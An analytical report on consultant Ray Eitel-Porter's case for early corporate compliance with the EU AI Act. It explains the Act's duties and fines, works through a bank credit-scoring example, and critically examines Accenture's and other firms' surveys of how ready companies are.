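# Ray Eitel-Porter on the EU AI Act and corporate readiness for AI regulation

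## Eitel-Porter's work and what the EU AI Act asks of companies

Ray Eitel-Porter is a consultant on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and the former head of responsible AI at the international consulting and technology company Accenture. Since the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, he has advised companies to put compliance measures in place before the law applies to them. He argues that compliance takes a long time and that AI sells better when customers trust it.

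"Responsible AI" is the business term for designing and using AI so that it is fair, explainable, safe, accountable and lawful. Eitel-Porter came to it through management. Cambridge Advance Online's *Ray Eitel-Porter* lists degrees in modern languages and business administration. He joined Accenture in 2013 and, according to Champions Speakers' *Ray Eitel Porter*, ran its Applied Intelligence business in the UK and Ireland before he took the global post. In that post he led client projects and designed Accenture's own AI compliance programme, the people, rules, checks and records a company uses to make sure it obeys the law. London Speaker Bureau's *Ray Eitel Porter* puts the programme's coverage at 750,000 employees in 120 countries, while AI Data Analytics Network's *Ray Eitel-Porter* gives 700,000 employees. Both figures are roughly Accenture's whole workforce, and neither measures how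 well the programme worked.

According to IRM UK's *Ray Eitel-Porter*, he left the full-time role in 2024 to write and advise independently. He advises through his own firm, Lumyz Advisory, and his book *Governing the Machine* came out in October 2025. He remains Senior Adviser for Responsible AI to Accenture and is a Senior Research Associate at the Intellectual Forum of Jesus College, Cambridge.

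Eitel-Porter and Accenture both sell advice on this subject, so a company that decides to start early is a likely customer for either of them. London Speaker Bureau describes multi-year programmes for a global bank, a global retailer and a health brand. Their length is consistent with Eitel-Porter's view that compliance is slow, but equally consistent with consultants' usual preference for long contracts. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from outside the consulting trade, and the best place to start is the law itself.

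### Risk tiers, roles and reach

As a regulation, the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) binds companies in every member state without needing national laws to implement it. It classifies AI by use, and the European Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices the Act bans, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk systems, which are allowed but face the strictest requirements. The third level requires only disclosure. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and publishers of deepfakes must label them. Most AI systems used in the EU fall into the last level, which includes spam filters and video games, and the Act adds no rules for them.

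A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, or be such a product itself, as some medical software is. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Because this second test depends on purpose, a language model that summarises meeting minutes becomes high-risk when a company uses it to rank job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models on which others build, have separate duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, set out in a chapter that was not in the 2021 proposal.

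The Act then divides the duties by role. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority; the 2021 proposal called it a "user". Most companies buy most of their AI, so they are deployers far more often than providers.

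The Act applies to companies outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market, or if they provide or deploy a system whose output is used in the EU. A recruiter in New York who screens candidates with software and sends the shortlist to a client in Paris would probably fall under it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, had already extended European law to some companies abroad. It governs how organisations collect, use and keep data about people, requires a legal ground for holding it, gives people rights to see, correct and delete it, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Many firms outside Europe came to follow it, but it applies to a foreign company only if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out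 that the AI Act goes further, because its reach depends on where the output is used. The drafting leaves some doubt about how much further. A recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, whereas the binding article refers only to output used there. Under the article's wording, a company could fall under the Act without ever having targeted Europe.

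### Duties for high-risk systems

Providers have most of the obligations. They must manage risk by identifying how the system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reducing those risks, testing the result, and repeating the process as the system changes. Their training and test data must be relevant to the people the system will assess and sufficiently representative of them, and providers must check the data for bias. They must write technical documentation that lets an authority assess compliance. The system must log its activity automatically so that someone can later trace how it produced a result. Providers must design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it, and make it as accurate, robust and secure against attack as its purpose requires. They must also give deployers clear instructions.

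Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces word for word, also places demands on the company behind the product. The provider needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures and named responsibilities for design, testing, data and records. Before the sale, it must put the system through a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the requirements. It must then draw up a formal declaration, affix the CE marking also used on toys and kettles, and register the system. After the sale, it must keep collecting information about users' experience, correct faults and report serious incidents. A substantial change to the system or its purpose requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*.

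### Fines and the original timetable

The 2021 proposal set the highest fine at €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The final law raised it to €35 million or 7%. A large company can be fined up to the higher of the two amounts.

In the final law, that headline figure applies only to the banned practices. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives a ceiling of €15 million or 3% for most other duties, including those on high-risk systems. The law became milder on these duties between proposal and enactment, as a comparison of the proposal's Article 71 with the present ceilings in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* shows.

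| Breach | 2021 proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30m or 6% | €35m or 7% |
| Poor data governance in a high-risk system | €30m or 6% | €15m or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20m or 4% | €15m or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10m or 2% | €7.5m or 1% |

A bank with a turnover of €2 billion that neglected its duties as a deployer could therefore be fined up to €60 million, less than half the €140 million it would risk at the 7% rate.

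The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, together with a duty to train staff in the use of AI, and the rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. An amendment has since moved the Annex III date to December 2027. Under the original timetable, a company with a hiring or credit system had two years to prepare after the Act entered into force, or a little over five if it started when the law was proposed.

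### A bank buys a credit-scoring system

A bank in the EU that buys software to score applicants for consumer loans must first determine whether the software is high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud. The bank's software is covered even if a loan officer makes the final decision, since the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a score that only supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage.

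The same examples place many other lending systems outside the category, including tools that value the house offered as security, chatbots that explain the application form, and models that monitor existing loans for early signs of default. A system that sorts customers for marketing is also outside, but only if its classes play no part in judging creditworthiness. To apply that condition, someone at the bank has to know where each model's output goes. In a large bank, where different departments have bought systems over many years, finding this out is a separate project.

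The seller is the provider, and it has to do its tasks in order, so extra staff can shorten the work only so far. It cannot complete the conformity assessment before it has tested the finished system, and the tests are of little use until the data are right. If a check of the training data finds almost no self-employed borrowers, for example, the seller has to obtain records on them, retrain the model, test it again and revise the documentation. If the software doesn't keep adequate logs, engineers have to add them. The seller doesn't have to wait for an outside body, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

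The bank has fewer duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must make sure any data it feeds in are relevant and representative, and watch how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the seller and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them. Applicants the bank turns down can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in the decision.

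Before first use, the bank must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Few private companies have this duty, but under Article 27 it applies to those that score credit or price life and health insurance. The bank must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It must then notify the authority of the results. Legislators added the assessment after the 2021 proposal, so a bank that had followed the proposal exactly that year would not have prepared for it.

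The Act gives no estimate of how long any of these steps takes, so the claim that a few weeks would not be enough has to rest on how the steps depend on one another. The bank's assessment must take account of the seller's information about the system's risks, so the bank cannot finish it until the seller has largely finished its own work. The bank also cannot describe its human oversight until it has chosen the people, trained them and settled when they may overrule a score. If a score comes without usable reasons, the bank cannot use it to explain a decision to a rejected applicant, and it may discover this only after signing the contract. These dependencies don't prove that a company needs five years, or even two, but they make it hard to see how a bank and a seller who both began in the last month could be ready by the deadline.

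Banks are also better prepared than most companies. Under the Act, a bank meets its monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law, and it can keep the logs with the records that this law already requires. It can base much of the rights assessment on the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. A recruitment agency buying software to rank candidates would have fewer existing procedures to build on, though it would not have to do the rights assessment.

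The bank can also become the provider without meaning to. Article 25 moves the provider's duties to any buyer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A bank that retrains the purchased model on its own loan book in a way the seller's assessment did not foresee may well have become the provider, and a bank that uses a general-purpose model to score applicants certainly has. It then has the provider's duties as well as its own. The original seller must provide documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Whether it did so is for the bank's lawyers to check before the purchase.

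## The case for preparing before the law was passed, 2020 to 2022

Six months before the European Commission proposed an AI law, Eitel-Porter was recommending much of the work the law would require. In *Beyond the promise*, Eitel-Porter (2020) argued that ethical principles for AI do little unless a company also has the means to enforce them. Most sets of principles already covered fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and privacy, but companies lacked a way to make sure that staff followed them.

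### Principles without governance

Eitel-Porter expected AI to cause companies three kinds of trouble. A company may break existing law, as Amazon might have done with a recruitment tool that learned from mostly male CVs to favour men. It may damage its brand. Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay a day after Twitter users began feeding it racist language. Or it may rely on a bought tool it does not understand. Accenture had seen one organisation use outside algorithms as black boxes until an independent review found biases in them. He blamed such failures on rushed development, developers checking their own work, models being used outside their original setting, and employees being reluctant to raise concerns.

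The examples show that AI projects go wrong, but they are weaker evidence that governance would have prevented the failures. Amazon's own team halted the recruitment tool during development, so the company caught that fault. Eitel-Porter did not compare companies that had strong controls with companies that lacked them.

Eitel-Porter recommends that a company start with principles that suit its own values and an ethics board to advise on strategy and approve particular uses. The company should then settle who makes the difficult decisions. A car insurer, for example, may have to ignore data showing that women have fewer accidents, which makes its prices lawful but less accurate. Someone must have the authority to accept that loss of accuracy, and the company must record who decided, when and why. It should also train everyone from senior leaders to data scientists, and have "red teams" of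 data scientists look for bias in their colleagues' models. Every model must pass an independent review before it goes live. Checks should continue afterwards, because a diagnostic tool tuned to a young population may work poorly for a hospital once older people move into the area.

Little of this was new. According to *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, Ronald Sandler and John Basl had recommended ethics committees, audits and training in their own Accenture report. In Ohio State University's *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?*, researchers who spent two years interviewing and surveying AI ethics professionals similarly concluded that management structures and processes matter more than matching principles to actions.

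Eitel-Porter also argued that governance has a commercial benefit because it helps a company expand its use of AI. Developers can track a few models in a spreadsheet. Once a company has many, new teams take over models they did not build, and they need the same documentation that an ethics review calls for. This is plausible, but the figure he cited does not measure the effect of governance. It came from Accenture research in which companies that scaled AI strategically reported nearly three times the return of companies running isolated trials. In 2021, Eitel-Porter, Corcoran and Connolly, in *Responsible AI*, credited a nearly threefold return to companies with "the right structures from the start", including attention to responsible AI. This is probably the same figure attached to a different comparison. In either version, the more successful companies may simply have been better managed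 overall.

### Reading the draft as a work plan

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 gave Eitel-Porter a new reason for the same programme. His article for the British trade association techUK, *The EU's AI Act* (Eitel-Porter, 2021), began with companies that had "likely" been "stuck in neutral", holding back from AI because they feared harming people and their own reputations, and because nobody agreed on how to use it safely. He thought this was particularly true of finance, health and the public sector. He argued that once a law settled what companies must do, they could invest with confidence, and the European AI market, which lagged behind other regions, might catch up.

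Others doubted that the proposal settled much. Two months earlier, AI associations from seven countries had complained in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the proposal lacked clear definitions and that its definition of AI took in almost any software. Eitel-Porter acknowledged that many details remained open, and claimed only that companies now had a much clearer sense of the likely requirements.

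He interpreted the provider's duties on risk management, quality management and monitoring as "a wide-ranging governance framework". The text supports this reading, because a provider cannot meet such duties by repairing one model and needs procedures that carry over from each project to the next. He added that advanced responsible AI frameworks already contained the necessary methods.

Eitel-Porter wrote the article for AI providers because, he said, many of Accenture's clients built their own models. The article is therefore less useful to companies that buy their AI.

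Drawing on a recent Accenture survey of practitioners, Eitel-Porter said that companies were finding it hard to move from principles to practice. Leaders avoided subjects such as discrimination, deadlines favoured short-term product success, and responsibility for the process was unclear. The survey was probably the 26 interviews with people working on responsible AI in industry described in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020); two of the paper's four authors had posts at Accenture. The paper found that misaligned incentives and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure were common. That finding supports having a law, because a law is outside pressure, but it also suggests why companies might ignore advice to prepare before the law arrives.

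The article recommends that a company first assess its existing governance, organisation and operations, and then carry out gap analyses and impact assessments to find out whether it is managing the risks of its AI from design to retirement. A gap analysis compares present practice with what the rules would require. After these assessments, the company will probably need to invest, for example in an AI ethics committee, a governance team drawn from several departments, frameworks for data ethics and risk management, and new roles. Assessing before spending makes sense because companies start from different places. Eitel-Porter noted that banks, unlike some other sectors, already had well-developed risk controls to build on. He gave no costs or durations for any of the work.

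### The "GDPR moment" and the grace period

By March 2022, Eitel-Porter was comparing the likely effect of the AI law with the GDPR's effect on personal data. Research Live's *'GDPR moment' looms for AI industry* (2022) reports that he made the comparison in a speech to a Market Research Society conference, where he also discussed deepfakes and social media algorithms that show people more of what they have already seen. He argued that the fault lay with the people applying the technology, so companies needed "ethical guardrails" for their processes, staff and data as well as for the technology itself.

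The comparison with the GDPR fits the law's influence on other countries better than its burden on organisations in the EU. In the techUK article, Eitel-Porter had already suggested that other countries might copy the EU's requirements, as they had with the GDPR. But almost every organisation holds personal data, whereas most AI systems are not high-risk. Even deepfakes, one of his main examples, faced little more than a disclosure rule. Many of the market researchers in the audience probably had no high-risk systems.

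In July 2022, after Accenture had surveyed executives about AI regulation, Eitel-Porter warned companies against a "wait and see" approach in insideBIGDATA's *New Accenture Research on Responsible AI Reveals How Organizations Can Prepare*. The proposed Act would have a two-year grace period between its entry into force and the date its duties applied, but in Accenture's experience "it can take large companies at least this long to become compliant".

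The warning came with a plan in four "pillars": clear principles and governance structures, backed by top management; a risk management framework; technology tools for qualities such as fairness and explainability; and a culture and training that tell employees how to act on the principles. *How executives can prioritize ethical innovation and data safety in A.I* (Gill, 2022) reports that Eitel-Porter explained at a *Fortune* event that October that the pillars came from work with clients, most of whom by then had principles and needed to put them into practice. When Naba Banerjee of Airbnb proposed money as a fifth pillar, Eitel-Porter agreed that little happens without it and pointed to the budgets that executives in the survey said they were planning.

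A year earlier, Eitel-Porter and his two co-authors had called Accenture's pillars organisational, operational, technical and reputational. By 2022 Accenture had added a pillar for risk management and no longer had a separate one for reputation, which suggests that the approaching law had changed how it presented much the same service. Neither version has a pillar for suppliers, although Eitel-Porter had listed opaque third-party tools among the main risks in 2020.

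### The argument from time

The July statement includes an argument for preparing early that applies even to a company that expects no benefit from regulation. The law is coming and will allow two years to comply, but a large company may need at least that long. A company that waits may therefore miss the deadline and risk a fine.

The case for starting early depends heavily on how far beyond two years the work runs. If the law enters into force on date E, the grace period is G and the company needs time T, the latest safe starting date is E + G − T. When T equals G, the company can wait for the final text and start on date E. Only a programme longer than two years has to begin before the law is in force. Under the original timetable for Annex III systems, a three-year programme had to start by August 2023, and only a four-year programme needed to start in August 2022, about when Eitel-Porter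 was urging companies to begin. Nobody knew these dates at the time, so a company with a slow programme had to allow for the law passing sooner than it did. This uncertainty is a better reason for an early start than the two-year estimate alone.

The estimate is hard to check. "Can take" implies that some large companies take that long but doesn't specify how many. No company had yet complied with the AI Act, so Accenture's experience must have come from other work, perhaps on the GDPR or on voluntary programmes. The GDPR had also given companies two years, and records of how long they took would have been useful evidence, but the statement includes none.

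A company might also object that the draft could change and waste its spending, and the draft did change. The European Parliament released proposed amendments less than two weeks before the publication of IPWatchdog's *The EU Is Throwing Stones in the Data Lake by Regulating AI* (2022), which likewise urged global companies to prepare at once. The definition of an AI system also changed. According to *EU's AI Act*, by Proskauer, a law firm that advises on compliance, the first version referred to particular techniques, while the final one follows the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The final wording covers some products that engineers would not normally call AI, so a company that prepared early could have listed the wrong systems.

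Eitel-Porter called his 2021 assessment preliminary because the proposal would probably change. In December 2022 he discussed the Act on the London Futurists podcast episode *Developing responsible AI, with Ray Eitel-Porter*. The host's written summary describes the Act's provisions as "far from finalised" but says large companies were already engaging with the EU because they take so long to change their processes. Eitel-Porter came closest to addressing this uncertainty in the techUK article, where he wrote that the "direction of travel" was clear enough for companies to start.

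That reply holds for some tasks better than others. Suppose a piece of work costs C and has a probability q of being useless under the final law. Suppose postponing it raises the chance of missing the deadline by p, and missing the deadline would cost the company L. On average, doing the work early saves money if pL is greater than qC. A list of the AI systems a company uses is cheap and useful under almost any version of the law, so q is close to zero. A complete technical file written to the 2021 draft costs much more and could easily need rewriting. Training and most of the assessments Eitel-Porter recommended first are cheap and likely to stay useful. His advice therefore withstands the objection if it means finding the gaps early, but not if it means finishing the compliance work before the rules are final.

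### The argument from trust

Eitel-Porter also argues that rules and good governance raise confidence in AI, that confidence leads to wider use, and that the companies that prepare first benefit most. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, an earlier paper, had connected governance with trust. Eitel-Porter includes in trust both a company's confidence that it can invest safely and its customers' confidence in the result, though one can rise without the other.

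The argument works for companies only if uncertainty about the rules is what holds them back. On the podcast, Eitel-Porter gave other reasons for the slow adoption of AI: people forgive machines' mistakes less readily than human ones, and large organisations take a long time to change their habits. A clear law would do little about either. Clear rules also have a drawback. Rakova and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into corporate privacy, note that broadly worded laws can make companies think harder and do more than the law requires, because their own specialists have to work out what is right.

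This argument is also in tension with the advice to start early. If companies are holding back because the rules are unsettled, a draft still under negotiation can give them only part of the confidence that a final law would.

The argument about customers holds only if they can tell a careful company from one that merely claims to be careful. The Act would eventually provide the CE marking and a public register of high-risk systems to help them do so. A company that prepared in 2022 had neither to show, so its customers largely had to take its word, and part of the benefit of preparing early would come only later.

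Once the marking and the register are introduced, every competitor in the same business will need them too, so they will no longer give any company an advantage. Eitel-Porter did not answer this objection in his statements of these years, but he did answer a related one, that the Act would hold European companies back against American and Chinese rivals. According to the podcast summary, he took the concern seriously but expected the Act to become a worldwide standard, as the GDPR had, and affect companies everywhere. If he was right, the first objection becomes stronger, since foreign competitors would also have to meet the same requirements.

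Early preparation could still bring two benefits. A company that is ready before the deadline may win cautious customers, though that lead is temporary. And if documentation and review make its models easier to maintain, as Eitel-Porter argued in 2020, the company gains even if its rivals do the same, with or without the law. This second benefit is the stronger part of the commercial case, and a company could test it by comparing how often its documented and undocumented models fail.

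### Compliance on paper

Both arguments assume that compliance work changes how a company behaves, which it may not. Rakova and colleagues saw a risk, familiar from other kinds of corporate compliance, that companies would adopt costly processes with only "cosmetic impact". *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, found that some responsible AI frameworks were "reputational window dressing", and that few companies with published principles say who is responsible for applying them.

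Eitel-Porter responded to this objection. In a July 2022 statement, he warned against treating compliance as "just checking a box", and in his 2020 paper he had proposed safeguards: reviewers independent of the developers, red teams, and ways for employees to report problems without reprisal. But in the same paper he suggested that companies start from catalogues of review questions and "archetypical answers" supplied by consultancies. A team in a hurry will be tempted to copy those answers, though he told companies to adapt the questions to their own situation.

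There was little evidence on whether the safeguards worked. In *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) examined 17 reviews of tools and frameworks for ethical AI, about half of them specific to health. Developers had produced most of these tools without a formal method. One of the reviews found that fewer than a third of the tools addressed how to judge whether they had been put into practice successfully, and tools for monitoring AI already in use were scarce. Eitel-Porter had called for monitoring and metrics in 2020, but left each company to choose what to measure.

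## What Accenture's surveys of executives found, 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, Eitel-Porter warned companies against waiting for the law as he presented an Accenture study called *From AI compliance to competitive advantage*. Accenture had surveyed 850 senior executives in 17 countries about their attitudes to AI regulation and their readiness for it. The study provided figures for two claims that he had until then based mostly on client work: that companies were unprepared, and that preparing would benefit them. The figures given here come from trade press reports.

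### The 2022 study

According to insideBIGDATA, 97% of the executives surveyed thought AI regulation would affect their company to some extent, and 95% thought the proposed EU AI Act would affect at least part of their business. "To some extent" covers even a company that only has to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot, which takes almost no preparation.

The figures on preparation were much lower. Only 6% of companies were fully prepared for near-term and continuing changes in regulation, and 4% had a cross-functional team for responsible AI. 55% had no specific roles for responsible AI, and 30% had no active indicators to measure it. Only 12% required their suppliers to meet responsible AI standards, although 77% both used and provided AI. The supplier figure is the most worrying for companies that buy AI, because they depend on information from their suppliers.

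Six percent of 850 executives is about 51 people. If Accenture had drawn its sample at random, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points, giving a true share of roughly 4.4% to 7.6%. The press coverage does not show that the sample was random, and the margin does not account for executives who misjudge their own companies.

It is also unclear who judged whether companies were prepared. In the same list of findings, 94% of companies struggled to put all the key elements of responsible AI into practice. Since 94 and 6 add up to 100, the two figures may be the same result stated in two ways. If so, "fully prepared" meant that a company had every element Accenture recommends, not that its executives believed it could comply with the law.

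A low figure was to be expected on either reading, because the Act had no final text in 2022 and nobody could have been fully prepared for it. The case for urgency depends on how many of the other companies were nearly ready and how many had done nothing, which the 6% figure doesn't show.

Four in five executives planned to commit at least 10% of their AI budget to meeting regulatory requirements by 2024. Their most common concerns were uncertainty about the timing and process of regulation (35%) and inconsistent standards between regions (34%). Eitel-Porter's argument from trust assumes that unsettled rules hold companies back, but these answers suggest that only about a third of executives considered this a leading concern.

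AI Data & Analytics Network's *New Research from Accenture Shows Only 6% of Enterprises are Ready* reports that 43% of respondents thought regulation would make it easier to industrialise and scale AI, and 41% thought it could help them attract or keep talent. Only 36%, or about 306 people, thought it would create opportunities for competitive advantage, the benefit named in the title of Accenture's study. The most popular answer is closer to Eitel-Porter's 2020 argument that good documentation helps a company run many models at once.

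### The two surveys of 2024

Accenture ran two larger surveys in 2024. Eitel-Porter did not co-write either report, but Arnab Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, co-wrote both. The reports are therefore Accenture's work and can serve only as evidence for or against Eitel-Porter's claims.

Accenture worked with Stanford University on *From compliance to confidence*, published by early 2025, and surveyed executives at 1,000 companies in 22 countries between January and March 2024. It sorted the companies into four stages of maturity. At the first, a company has principles but acts on them case by case. At the second, it has a strategy and a process for assessing risk. At the third, it applies its controls across the whole organisation. At the fourth, which Accenture calls "pioneer", it also anticipates new risks and works with its suppliers on theirs. Overall, 8% of companies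 were at the first stage, 78% at the second, 14% at the third and none at the fourth.

The overall score combines three others, and companies did much better on organisational maturity than on operational maturity. Organisational maturity covers matters such as leadership, governance and training, and 72% of companies reached its third or fourth stage. About 7% reached those stages of operational maturity, which covers the safeguards a company has put to use, and fewer than 1% were pioneers. Newsbytes.PH used that last figure in its headline, *Less than 1% of firms prepared for AI-related risks*. Accenture's explanation is that companies overestimate their readiness.

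Some of the gap comes from the scoring. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), an academic paper on the same survey, describes the method. A company still rolling out a framework for managing AI risk earned 75 points out of 100 for that item of organisational maturity. But a company still rolling out a safeguard, such as testing a model's performance across demographic groups, earned nothing for it on the operational scale, which counted only finished measures. Companies may well be better at policies than at safeguards, but the scoring exaggerates the difference.

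The sample also leaned towards companies already engaged with AI risk or regulation. Reuel and colleagues accepted only executives with some knowledge of their company's responsible AI decisions, at companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. They screened out any company that neither saw a relevant AI risk nor expected regulation within five years. This somewhat inflated the finding that 77% of companies faced AI regulation or expected it within five years, because the screening removed some that would have said no. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge other biases, including respondents' wish to give a respectable answer.

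Reuel and colleagues found that companies with more exposure to regulation scored lower on both organisational and operational maturity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an approaching law makes companies prepare. They suggest that exposure makes the work more complicated. In its own report, Accenture is more positive about regulation and suggests that national AI policy, investment and rules have probably helped companies in countries such as Singapore, India and Germany to lead. Neither explanation has been tested, and companies under heavy regulation may simply use AI for riskier purposes.

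Accenture conducted the second survey jointly with Amazon Web Services and reported it in *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024). The survey covered 1,009 executives in 15 countries, all at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, in September and October 2024, just after the Act entered into force. Fewer than 1% felt fully prepared to adapt to new AI laws over the next five years.

Accenture also used this survey to estimate that the work takes five years. Executives reported their company's current stage, its stage 18 months earlier and the stage they expected it to reach in another 18 months. On average, companies moved up one stage every 18 months. The typical company was two years into its programme and at the second stage, so Accenture added three years for the two remaining stages.

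A company should not need to reach the fourth stage to comply with a law, because Accenture describes companies at the third stage as already having measures in place to help them meet their legal obligations. By the same arithmetic, reaching the third stage takes about three and a half years. To meet the Act's original deadline for Annex III systems, a programme of that length had to start by February 2023, 18 months before the law entered into force. This supports Eitel-Porter's argument about time better than his own figure of "at least" two years did. The estimate is rough, because half of it is a forecast and the other half depends on memory. It also covers a company's entire responsible AI programme, whereas many companies would have only a few high-risk systems to bring into line.

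### Why the surveys do not show a trend

| Survey | Respondents | What counted as ready | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, 2022 | 850 executives, 17 countries | Fully prepared for near-term and ongoing regulatory change | 6% |
| Accenture and Stanford, early 2024 | 1,000 executives, 22 countries | Top stage of operational maturity | 0.8% |
| Accenture and AWS, autumn 2024 | 1,009 executives, 15 countries | Feels fully prepared for new AI laws over five years | Under 1% |

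In the table, readiness appears to collapse as the law comes closer, but other figures from the same surveys suggest that it rose. In 2022, 4% of companies had a cross-functional responsible AI team, and in early 2024, 51.8% reported a "cross-discipline" one. Such teams are unlikely to have become 13 times as common in two years. The later question was probably easier to answer yes to, and the later sample probably contained more companies with something to report.

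Accenture also changed its definitions. In 2022, 77% of companies were both users and providers of AI. In the 2024 survey, 28% both bought and developed AI models, which Accenture's report describes as a recent increase from "few companies". The two figures can't be used to show a change over time, but both can be right if a company that builds a product on someone else's model counts as a provider but not as a developer.

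Budgets allow a more useful comparison, because four in five of the 2022 executives had set a 10% spending target for 2024. In 2024, 42% of the companies in the Stanford survey were spending more than 10% on responsible AI, a broader category than the 2022 target covered, so 10% should have been easier to reach. In the same survey, 79% planned to pass 10% within the next two years. The samples differ and the thresholds don't match exactly, but it looks as though about half the intended spending was behind schedule and executives had set a similar target again.

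### Gains that executives expect

Respondents to the Stanford survey estimated that a company's AI-related revenue would rise by 18%, on average, once it became a pioneer in responsible AI. Accenture has repeated this figure more than any other. AI-related revenue means sales of products and services that use AI. If these make up a tenth of a company's sales, its total revenue would rise by 1.8%.

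No company in the survey was a pioneer, so none of the respondents could have described their own results. Accenture nevertheless cited the estimate in the AWS report to support the statement that responsible AI "actively drives value". Other estimates of this kind are unstable. In early 2024, executives thought that one major AI incident would cost their company 24% of its market value. A few months later, the executives in the AWS survey put the loss at 31% of enterprise value, a related measure that also accounts for debt.

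Accenture also made the answers about motives look more one-sided than they were. It contrasted the 49% of companies that saw responsible AI as a source of revenue growth with the 29% that saw it as "mainly" a compliance matter. But executives could tick as many descriptions as they liked, and the compliance option did not include the word "mainly". Competitive advantage was chosen by 37%, almost the same share as in 2022.

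In the AWS report, Accenture used such expectations to model when the spending pays off, which it defines as the year when annual benefits cover annual costs. At that point, a company still has to recover the losses of earlier years. A company that spreads its investment over five years reaches that point after five years, and one that invests the same total over three years reaches it after three. Faster spending has to bring faster gains in this model because it assumes that maturity rises with spending and revenue rises with maturity.

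The model is also hard to reconcile with the argument from time. If money can compress five years of work into three, a company that starts late can make up much of the delay by spending more. Eitel-Porter's view that large organisations change slowly implies that it can make up little or none of it.

Accenture's commercial interest shows in the choice of examples and remedies. The AWS report credits responsible AI with stopping $20 billion of fraud at Mastercard, but the example does not separate the effect of governance from that of the fraud-detection system itself. The report then recommends a platform that Accenture and AWS sell together. No company has reached the top stage, so every reader is also a potential customer. This does not make the executives' answers false, but it is a reason to give more weight to what they reported having done than to the benefits they predicted.

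### Surveys by other organisations

Other organisations have also found most companies unready, though the share varies with the wording of the question. Accenture found 6% of companies fully prepared in spring 2022. That same spring, MIT Sloan and the Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,093 people at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million, and a quarter said they had a fully mature responsible AI programme. That quarter may refer to a smaller group of respondents, since only 52% of companies practised any responsible AI and 79% of those called their efforts limited, which leaves about 11% of the whole sample with more than limited efforts.

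AICPA and CIMA's *Global Survey Reveals Growing AI Adoption Gap* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,735 executives by the accountants' association and North Carolina State University in autumn 2025. Between 24% and 27% reported adequate AI talent, IT systems or regulatory preparedness. Among the 453 organisations that AI had already changed most, 51% considered themselves ready for regulation. "Adequate" is easier to claim than "fully prepared", so the higher share does not prove progress since 2022.

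A survey of European employers by the employment law firm Littler is a closer comparison because it covered the AI Act itself. Allwork.Space's *Only 18% Of European Employers Are Ready* (2025) reports that 18% felt very prepared, less than a year before most of the high-risk duties were then due to apply. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Eitel-Porter's warning, since it comes from outside Accenture and from after the law's text was final. However, law firms, like Accenture, sell compliance advice.

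Managers can also overestimate how prepared they are. In a Deloitte survey of 500 managers in Germany, reported by Tech Monitor, 35.7% felt well prepared for the Act, but only 26.2% of companies had actively begun preparing. At least a quarter of the confident managers therefore worked at companies that had not started. Some of these companies may have had little to do, but others had probably not checked what the Act required of them.

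The consulting and accounting firm EY (2025) asked 975 senior executives, all with some responsibility for AI, to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average, 12% answered correctly, compared with 11% of chief risk officers. EY decided which answers were right, and it sells help with such controls. Even so, executives who cannot identify the right control are poorly placed to judge whether their company has it, and nearly all the readiness figures depend on that judgement.

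Two further surveys, both involving EY, show how much results depend on the question. Poland Insight reports that over 70% of medium and large companies in Poland were taking action to meet the Act's requirements, 13 percentage points more than a year earlier. Vienna.at reports that 64% of companies had taken few or no measures, according to a survey EY conducted with the data company CRIF and the events company Business Circle. A company that had held one training session could truthfully say both that it was taking action and that it had taken few measures. The Polish survey is still useful because EY has repeated it and can compare results from year to year.

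### Studies that measure results

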